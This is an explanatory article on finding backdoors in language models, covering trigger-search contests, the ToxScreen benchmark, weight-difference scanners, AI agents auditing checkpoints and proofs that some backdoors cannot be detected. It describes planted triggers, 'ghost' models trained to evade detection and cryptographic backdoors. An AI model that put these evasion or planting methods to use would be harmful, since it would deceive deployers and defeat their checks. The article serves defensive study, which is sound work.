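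The 2023 contest moved to language models. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 outputs. Contestants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other triggers. The winning team's hundreds of strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the right outputs, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Sentences picked at random from similar text score about 0.14 for similarity, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). So the team's strings revealed almost nothing about the planted triggers.

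Contestants did better in 2024, when they could compare related models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The two best teams guessed that the tokens in the triggers were the ones whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) had changed most during poisoning. By comparing the five models, one team reduced 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The other found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The organisers had helped by revealing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare.

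### What ToxScreen tests

In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark released in July 2026, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or related model. The defender also doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

The researchers fine-tuned six original models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, to produce about 800 backdoored models. They planted four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. Some triggers were fixed text, either the token "pls" or the phrase "the year is 2027". Others were references to Joe Biden, requests written in Gen-Z slang, or any discussion of Elon Musk. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every configuration, they also trained a clean control on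 the same kind of data without the poisoned examples.

Not every backdoor worked. The table gives the strongest one for each behaviour and model. The figure in brackets is the rate for the same model without the trigger.

| Planted behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
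| Labels harmful requests safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Answers very negatively | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Disparages Elon Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

There is little to find in the 70-billion-weight model trained to answer negatively, so a scanner that finds nothing there has hardly failed. The Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so it would probably fail an ordinary safety test.

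### Trying one token after another

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to this list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. *ToxScreen* describes this as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That is true only if "effective" means more effective than nearly all the other candidates. In the OLMo model that labelled harmful requests as safe, 22 other candidates ranked above the trigger, and in a Qwen model trained to comply with harmful requests, 344 other candidates did.

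In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful requests as safe, so a defender would have had no reason to single out the trigger. The result was much clearer in three other models trained to mislabel requests. In those, the trigger worked 83–100% of the time, and no candidate stood out in the same way in the clean controls.

The larger problem is that the researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates. They also inserted each candidate in the same place the trigger had appeared in training, which a real defender wouldn't know. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger when testing it, but not that a real defender would have the trigger on their list.

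This hardly matters for a one-token trigger. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token 19% of the time, but a defender could test every token with about five times as much work. Longer triggers are much harder to search exhaustively, because a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴸ sequences of length *L*. The times below assume 150 prompts per candidate and a system that produces 1,000 answers a second.

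| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 78 years |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10 million years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ years |

Testing each candidate on a single prompt would make the search 150 times faster, which is enough to make it practical for two-token triggers but not for five-token ones. For those, the defender has to narrow the search first. In the 2024 contest, comparing related models narrowed the pool to 62 tokens, which left about 900 million five-token sequences instead of 3 × 10²². If a backdoor responds to part of its trigger, a one-token search might also find a fragment that works.

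### Why gradient searches find jailbreaks

A defender can also build a trigger step by step, using the model's gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input affect the output. *ToxScreen* reports that three such methods never recovered a planted trigger, but it describes only two of them.

The first, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token suffix, *s*, at the end of a harmful request, *x*. It tries to minimise

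−log *P*("Sure, here is" | *x* + *s*),

which is small if the model is likely to begin its answer with those words. At each step, GCG uses the gradients to pick 256 promising replacements for each token, tests a random batch of 256 changes, and keeps the best one. After at most 300 steps, it has tested no more than about 77,000 suffixes. The second method also rewards suffixes that push the model's internal state away from refusal.

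Both searches found jailbreaks, which are unplanted strings that make a model ignore its safety training. The formula doesn't favour a planted trigger over a jailbreak, and a model may have a great many jailbreaks, so the search usually finds one of those first. The gradients may also do little to help find the trigger. If a backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, nearly correct strings may work no better than random ones.

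Earlier contests had the same difficulty. Maloyan and colleagues found that searches starting from a planted trigger could easily move to a string that scored better. In the contest with five Llama models, one team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made a model's answers more harmful than the trigger did.

ToxScreen's test may be a little unfair to these methods, because it counts a trigger as recovered only when the search result coincides with it. If that means an exact match, a search for five-token strings can never recover "pls", which is shorter. But even a looser rule wouldn't help a defender tell a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, since clean models have jailbreaks too.

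### Using curvature to tell triggers from jailbreaks

The researchers looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks affect the model's calculations. They first measure how strongly a model with weights θ is inclined to refuse an input *x*:

*B*(θ, *x*) = ⟨*h*(θ, *x*), *d*⟩.

Here *h* is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, *d* is the direction in which that state moves when the model refuses, and the brackets give how far *h* points along *d*. For other behaviours, *d* is the corresponding direction.

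They then calculate

*M* = ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x* and σ₁ = ‖*M*‖.

*M* describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Since it contains second derivatives, the researchers call this a curvature analysis. σ₁ is the largest effect that an input change of fixed size can have. When a model refuses normally, σ₁ is large. The researchers' idea is that a planted trigger sends the calculation around the weights responsible for refusal, so σ₁ drops, while a jailbreak only makes refusal less likely. For each candidate *c*, they therefore calculate the ratio

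ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak added and 2 with a planted trigger added instead. The ratios to the original value are 0.9 and 0.2, so the defender would investigate the trigger first, even if both strings made the model comply.

The researchers kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80. They report that this filter removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In an accompanying article, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who developed ToxScreen, say that combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered 42% of the triggers, while the two gradient searches recovered none.

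It's hard to judge how useful this would be in practice, because the paper claims a low rate of false detections but gives no figure. With 24,000 candidates, a method that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 24 false triggers for every model. The method section also sets the limit for the ratio at 0.70, while the main comparison uses 0.80. A defender would need a limit chosen in advance and tested on new models. The curvature scan also only ranks strings already on the list, so it doesn't shrink the search for a long trigger.

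### Side effects of poisoning

Poisoning sometimes left signs a defender could notice without finding the trigger. Average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean controls. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points, falling in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rising in those trained to be negative.

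A deployer who sees only a model's current TruthfulQA score can't tell whether it has changed. The researchers suggest that an unusual score can reveal tampering, but they identified the changes by comparing each model with its clean control, which the defender doesn't have under their own rules.

The researchers also consider a model suspicious if many random strings can jailbreak it. This vulnerability is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards.

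A careful attacker can try to avoid side effects, so the researchers trained some "ghost" models to keep their internal states and outputs on clean prompts close to the original model's. This worked for some backdoors that make answers negative. Excluding the Llama 8B models, which the training ruined, ghost models with this type of backdoor responded to their triggers 68% of the time on average and gave negative answers 3% of the time without them. Backdoors that suppress refusals became much weaker, working 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% in comparable models without the ghost training. The successful ghost models would probably be harder to detect by comparing activations on ordinary prompts, but the researchers don't report testing this.

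A deployer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it, so rejecting a suspect model is safer than trying to repair it. When the researchers removed half of the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another), compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that make answers negative were more persistent. They still worked 61–81% of the time after the researchers removed 90% of the targeted parts, although the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues also say that a defender can't be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

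### Topics and people as triggers

When a trigger is an idea, there is no single wording to recover. For the Joe Biden backdoors, the researchers trained models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model had evidently learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended. This makes the defender's work easier, because testing a list of politicians could reveal the backdoor even if Biden isn't on it.

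The models with Elon Musk backdoors disparage him when he comes up, so the attack needs no inserted text. *ToxScreen* calls this the hardest attack in the benchmark to notice. A search through individual tokens may miss it, especially if the test prompts are about other things.

But a defender who fears this kind of bias could question the model about a list of public figures instead of searching through tokens. Asking 100 questions about each of 10,000 figures would take a million answers, fewer than the 3.6 million for the token search. Deciding which results are suspicious would be harder, because a clean model will also speak more harshly of some people than of others. The method would also miss a private individual or small company that wasn't on the list.

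The researchers think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use. ToxScreen contains no such triggers.

### Does the defender need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's abilities and passes ordinary audits. They argue that nobody can defend against such a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Their first reason is that a search for any text that sharply changes the output would find many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find.

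Microsoft says its scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which seems to contradict this. The scanner found most of the test backdoors through text the models had memorised, so the second reason doesn't hold for every backdoor that stays hidden in normal use.

Further evidence comes from TrojAI's April 2024 round, in which one team separated clean from poisoned language models perfectly. The team looked for sequences whose first part predicts the rest unusually well, a sign that the model has memorised them. The team's score doesn't depend on whether the memorised text is harmful. However, the round included only reliable backdoors with fixed triggers and responses, which are probably the easiest to find through memorisation.

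If Hughes and colleagues replied that a backdoor with such traces isn't a good one, their second reason would be true almost by definition, as they nearly concede, and it wouldn't show how many real backdoors leave no such traces. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but knowing the attacker's aim wouldn't necessarily help with those either.

Their first reason is stronger, and Microsoft's method partly supports it. The scanner can find suspicious text even if its user doesn't know the attacker's aim, but the final test that confirms a backdoor has to check for the specific behaviour the user fears.

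The disagreement is mostly about when the defender needs that knowledge. ToxScreen's token search uses it to rank every candidate, while Microsoft's scanner uses it mainly at the end. ToxScreen doesn't include Microsoft's scanner in its comparison. It says the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which doesn't cover triggers that can appear elsewhere.

A deployer could combine the two approaches by testing only the candidate triggers that Microsoft's scanner finds. Suppose it fears ten behaviours and has 150 test prompts for each. Testing 24,000 tokens against all ten behaviours would take 36 million answers, while testing ten candidates from the scanner would take 15,000. The smaller search would work only if the model had memorised its trigger, and both searches would miss a behaviour that the deployer hadn't thought of.

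## Reading the weights for signs of editing

A trigger search finds a backdoor only if it tries the right input or something close to it. But the weights that produce the backdoor are in the file whether or not the trigger appears, so a verifier can also inspect the weights directly. Two Microsoft studies from November 2026 tested ways to do this.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished model by changing a tiny fraction of its weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this in models that can work as AI agents, by editing fewer than ten neurons without retraining the model.

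Tanveer ran a small test modelled on Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers. The planted response appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from a model poisoned through training, but in none of 39 from an edited model, which had no poisoned text to memorise.

### Subtracting a trusted copy

Tanveer's edited copy of Phi-2 differed from the original in 6,092 of 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The two models had the same most likely next token at every position tested in eight prompts, and their probabilities were very close. The probabilities of two harmless fine-tunes of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds were about 3,800 times as far apart by the same measure. GPT-2 is a different model, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary prompts clearly had little chance of revealing the edit.

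A verifier with a clean copy can find the edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Here is an invented matrix with four rows:

| Row | Reference | Suspect | Difference | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21, −0.40, 0.13 | 0.21, −0.40, 0.13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08, 0.17, 0.52 | −0.08, 0.17, 0.52 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.05, −0.22 | 0.33, 0.01, −0.22 | 0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.05 |
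| 4 | −0.45, 0.11, 0.09 | −0.45, 0.11, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The third row of the suspect weights doesn't stand out from the others, but after subtraction it is the only nonzero row. The size of the change is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

In a real model, some rows may differ for harmless reasons, so Tanveer calculates a z-score for each row:

*z* = (size of the row's change − average size) / standard deviation of the sizes.

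A row with a score above 3 counts as an outlier. The edited Phi-2 had a maximum score of 226. If only one of *n* rows has changed, its score is √(*n* − 1), however small the change is. That gives 1.7 for the four rows above and 226 for a matrix with 51,200 rows, the size of Phi-2's vocabulary table. The score therefore shows that nearly all of the change is in one row, but not whether the change is large or harmful.

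If the suspect model should be identical to the original, comparing hashes reveals a change with less work than subtracting the weights. Subtraction also shows where the change is, and a verifier can still try it when the two models should differ in some ways.

### A scanner that rated every clean model "suspicious"

Many verifiers have no clean copy, so Tanveer's scanner can also work without one. It gives the model rare and special tokens in various chat formats, looks for unusual internal values, and checks the output for actions such as starting a program or downloading a file. It rates the model "backdoored" if it finds such an action, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker oddities, and "clean" if it finds neither. A scan took between 7 seconds and about two and a half minutes.

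Tanveer reports results for 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner rated four of those five "backdoored". It rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", and it rated no model "clean".

A deployer that accepted only models labelled "clean" would therefore have accepted none. If it had instead rejected only those labelled "backdoored", it would have caught 80% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. But with so few models, the true detection rate could be from 28% to 99%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 16%. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules on these same models, and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other, so performance on new models could be worse.

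In this sample, a "suspicious" rating was weak evidence that a model was clean, despite its name, because every clean model got that rating and only one in five backdoored models did. If those rates held elsewhere, the rating would cut the odds of a backdoor to a fifth of what they had been. It wouldn't help a verifier decide which of many "suspicious" models to examine first.

The "backdoored" rating is more useful because it comes with evidence. In one Llama model, the scanner found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator. A verifier can try those tokens on an isolated machine, without carrying out the requests, and see whether the original model reacts the same way.

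But the rating depends on the backdoor producing an action. When Tanveer planted a backdoor in GPT-2 that produced other text, the scanner rated the model only "suspicious", the same rating it gave every clean model.

### AI agents as auditors

Zeng and colleagues had two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, inspect the weights of 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. An agent started a new session for each checkpoint and had up to two hours to study the weights and run the model. It had no reference model and no information about the trigger or where an edit might be. The agent could answer that the checkpoint was tampered with or clean, or say that it couldn't tell.

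| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra passed no edited checkpoints because it passed none at all. Opus passed 96 of the clean checkpoints and 47 of the edited ones, so its "clean" verdict reduces the odds that a checkpoint has this kind of edit by only a little more than half.

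A "tampered" verdict from either agent was much more informative. Astra was about 75 times as likely to give that verdict for an edited checkpoint as for a clean one, and Opus was 29 times as likely. These ratios are imprecise because Astra raised only one false alarm and Opus only two.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as detectable by frontier agents. The agents did detect most of these edits, but a deployer who relied on Opus would have accepted 41% of the edited checkpoints.

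The agents' success seems to depend on analysing the weights with software. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to identify a backdoored adapter (a small set of added weights) by reading the raw numbers without tools. It was right in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing.

Researchers have also trained a language model to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for detecting one group of backdoors and 0.81 for a more varied set, but only in very small networks. The method becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

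An agent can also mistake normal features for tampering. In an earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, though an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. It also reported tampering in the clean version of the same model.

### A faster detector for one kind of edit

Two hours per checkpoint is a long time for a hub with many uploads, so Zeng and colleagues also built a statistical detector that looks at the neurons in one layer of the model. Each neuron has three lists of weights. Two of them, *g* and *u*, determine how strongly it responds to the text so far, and the third, *d*, determines what it adds to the model's output.

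The detector combines five measurements. One looks for a neuron whose three lists are unusually large or small taken together:

*s* = maxₙ |*z*(log‖*g*ₙ‖ + log‖*u*ₙ‖ + log‖*d*ₙ‖)|,

where ‖*g*ₙ‖ is the length of neuron *n*'s first list, treated as a vector, and *z* compares the neuron with others in the layer. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the lengths. If each list is three times as long as usual, the product is 27 times the usual value, so the neuron stands out more clearly than it would on any one list. The second measurement looks for a neuron that ranks near the top or bottom on all three lists.

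The other three concern the neuron with the largest output list. They measure how unusual that list's size is, whether the list strongly favours one token, and whether the neuron's first two lists point in the same direction.

The researchers fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66:

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
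| First two | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Last three | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

A language model that had seen the attack's code suggested the first two measurements, and the researchers chose the last three because they knew how the attack worked. All five therefore suit this kind of edit, and the researchers didn't test the detector on any other kind.

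All the edited checkpoints also came from three base models. The researchers split the checkpoints at random, so edited versions of the same three models were in both the training and test sets. Most of the clean checkpoints came from other models, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the three base models. A more demanding test would leave every version of one base model out of the training set and check whether the detector could still find edits in them.

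Attackers might also adapt. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an edit of this kind must leave at least one neuron with a large product of lengths. The minimum size of that product falls as the edit is spread over more neurons, so the guarantee then offers less protection.

### Why most alarms would be false

In the test, slightly more than half of the checkpoints were edited. On a public hub, the share would presumably be far smaller. If a share π of checkpoints is tampered with, and a check has detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are true is

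π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with and a hub scans 100,000 of them. The detector would catch about 91 of the 100 tampered checkpoints but also flag about 9,670 clean ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

The next table applies the formula to the detector and to the agents' "tampered" verdicts:

| Tampered checkpoints | True alarms, detector | True alarms, GPT-6 Astra | True alarms, Claude Opus 5.5 |
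|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 89% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not yet seen attackers using the technique. If that is because almost nobody uses it, even the last row may be optimistic.

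If one in 1,000 models has been edited, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be true. Showing that with reasonable confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The researchers tested 31 and got three false alarms, so the detector's actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

A hub could run the detector on every model and have Astra audit only the flagged ones. If the two made independent errors, about 41% of the models that both flagged would have been tampered with, even if only one in 1,000 models on the hub had been. Together they would catch about two thirds of the edits. But their errors are probably related, since both look for odd features in the same weights. The hub would also need to audit nearly 10,000 of its 100,000 models, at up to two hours each.

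If a deployer thought there was a 50% chance of tampering, an alarm from the detector would raise that to about 90%, provided the suspected edit was of the kind the detector is designed to detect.

### Fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies

A reference model helps most when the suspect model should be almost identical to it. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little. If it had moved every row in the invented matrix by 0.04 to 0.06, the edited row's change of 0.05 would no longer stand out.

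Tanveer compared three altered copies of a Llama model with the original:

| Altered copy | Tensors changed | Highest *z*-score |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored by editing weights | 3 | 20.4 |
| Backdoored by fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned | 196 | 14.1 |

The check flagged all three copies. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing models with their base models because fine-tuning changes many weights, while their kind of edit changes a few by a lot. This comparison helps distinguish the first copy from the other two, but the second and third look almost the same.

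A merge combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Subtracting one of the originals leaves the contributions of the others, so a verifier needs every original and the proportions in which the publisher mixed them. Quantization rounds almost every weight, and the rounding errors can hide a small edit. The verifier can avoid this problem by quantizing the trusted original with the same program and settings and comparing the two quantized copies, but publishers don't always record the settings.

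*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports how often legitimate changes cause false alarms in the related task of detecting whether a model's owner has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The audit measures how much of the weight change lies in a single direction and how much the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. On model families left out of the calibration, it detected 90% of the models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged 11% of the legitimate fine-tunes and merges. The weight measurement alone can't show whether a change weakened or strengthened refusals.

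A verifier can learn what ordinary fine-tuning looks like by making clean fine-tunes of the base model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. After Khilar corrected for what was normal in clean fine-tunes, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 500 million weights.

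Comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tunes can give misleading results if they were trained differently. For this reason, Khilar's method at first flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after correcting for the overall size of the changes. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the measurement low, the method identified none of their triggers, although every backdoor still worked.

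Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a stricter control by training clean models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as high in the clean models as in the backdoored ones, so it had detected that a model had learned to recognise a phrase, not that the phrase activated a backdoor.

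Another of their methods builds on *Watch the Weights* (2025), which monitors fine-tuned models by analysing how their weights differ from the base model's. The new method translates the weight changes into tokens, and in 11 of 12 settings the top ten included a word describing the hidden behaviour. The researchers also tried two kinds of evasion. One hid backdoors only from methods that compare outputs or activations, and the other hid them only from methods that compare weights. No method withstood both, which is a good reason to compare both weights and behaviour.

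### What a declared base model adds

If a publisher declares which model it started from, the verifier can subtract that model's weights from the published model's weights to see what changed. If the publisher also describes the intended changes, the verifier can check the difference for signs of other changes.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this with fine-tunes of a Gemma model with 270 million weights. Some had a backdoor that made the code they wrote send web requests to the wrong address. A script subtracted the base model's weights from each fine-tune's, worked out which tokens the changes affected most, and listed them on one page. In one example, the correct address ended in "test" and the wrong one in "invalid". Where the model was about to write "test", the changes favoured "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes used for comparison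 had that change.

GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a brief explaining what the fine-tuning was for. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said the new address was intentional, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47, even though the weights were the same.

If one model in 1,000 were tampered with, about 96% of alarms would be false even at the false positive rate of 2.2%. The method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address and all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. When Astra instead read a comparison of the two models' predictions on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. A deployer that has the base model should therefore run both models and compare their predictions, in addition to subtracting their weights.

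A publisher may declare the wrong base model. Hurtado's audit still worked after an honest mistake, such as naming an earlier version of the right base model. But when the declared base was a model with its refusals removed, the audit missed both of the altered models tested. A publisher could also submit the same altered model as both candidate and base, which would make the difference between their weights zero. Hurtado concludes that the verifier needs independent proof of the base model's identity, such as a hash signed by its original publisher.

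A genuine base model can also contain a backdoor, and subtraction won't reveal it if the fine-tuning left the backdoor's weights unchanged.

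## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected, and the alternative of checking the training

Trigger searches and weight inspections miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model, no method can catch every backdoor, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe.

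Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The model's inputs are the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It can then sell this service to customers the bank would otherwise reject.

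### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this theory consists of two procedures. The first trains a model *h*′ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The trigger can therefore be different for every input, whereas most tests of backdoor scanners use a fixed phrase.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish *h*′ from a model *h* that comes from honest training. Formally, for every tester *A* whose running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter *n*,

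|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*),

where 1 is the tester's verdict "backdoored" and ε(*n*) eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other fraction of this form. The tester is thus almost exactly as likely to accuse an honest model as a backdoored one.

Black-box undetectability requires this only for testers with black-box access, while white-box undetectability is much stronger because it requires this even for testers that see every weight.

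Both definitions are compatible with using hashes, because the theory is about a verifier that has to judge a newly trained model that has no trusted hash.

### A signature hidden in a loan application

The first result applies to any training procedure. The company takes an honest model *h* and adds a check for a digital signature. It treats each application as three parts: the main details *w*, one bit *y* that states the desired answer, and *n* further bits σ that have little effect on an ordinary decision. The altered model works as follows:

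*h*′(*w*, *y*, σ) = the answer stated by *y*, if σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*h*′(*w*, *y*, σ) = *h*(*w*, *y*, σ), otherwise.

The model contains only the public key, which is enough to check signatures. To get a loan approved, the company sets *y* to "approve", signs the application with its private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits.

The two models give different answers only if the application contains a valid signature. Finding such an application without the private key would therefore mean forging a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme is secure. The bank would fail to find one even if it had the honest model for comparison. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography already depends on the existence of such functions.

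The backdoor is also "non-replicable". A bank employee who collected many of the doctored applications could not use them to make a new one, because each signature is valid for only one set of details.

White-box access does help the bank here. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so an expert reading the network might find it. The bank could then reject the model because it contained an unexplained component, although it still couldn't produce an application that triggered the backdoor.

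Further training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers proved that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. A bank would probably notice if its fine-tuning had no effect, so a careful attacker would presumably protect only the backdoor this way.

In practice, this result matters most for hosted models. A hosting company can put a signature check in the program that serves the model, and a prompt can easily hold a signature. A customer could not then expose the backdoor with canary prompts or statistical comparisons of answers, however many questions they asked.

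### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The second result is about white-box access, and it covers only some simple networks. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)).

Here *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of each number in *g*ᵢ times the matching number in the input *x*, and *b*ᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ.

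The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully but chooses the lists *g*ᵢ so that their products with a secret key *k* are all close to a half-integer, such as 1.5 or −0.5. Adding *k* to the input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. In this invented example, the model has three features:

| Weight | Position before, in turns | Cosine | Shift from the key | Position after | Cosine |
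|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.60 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.81 | 2.5 | 2.90 | 0.81 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−0.62** | | | **0.62** |

The bank refuses the loan if the sum is negative, so adding the key gets it approved. The method doesn't depend on what the model has learned, because the key reverses every feature at once.

The bank can inspect all the lists, but they look like ordinary random numbers unless it knows the direction of *k*. Distinguishing them from lists generated honestly is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The guarantee depends on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. Goldwasser and colleagues built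 a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Their proof that this backdoor is undetectable relies on the assumption that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many random variables, is hard.

Unlike the signature, this key is easy to steal. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other application. If the bank keeps records of its inputs, the same difference might also show up repeatedly.

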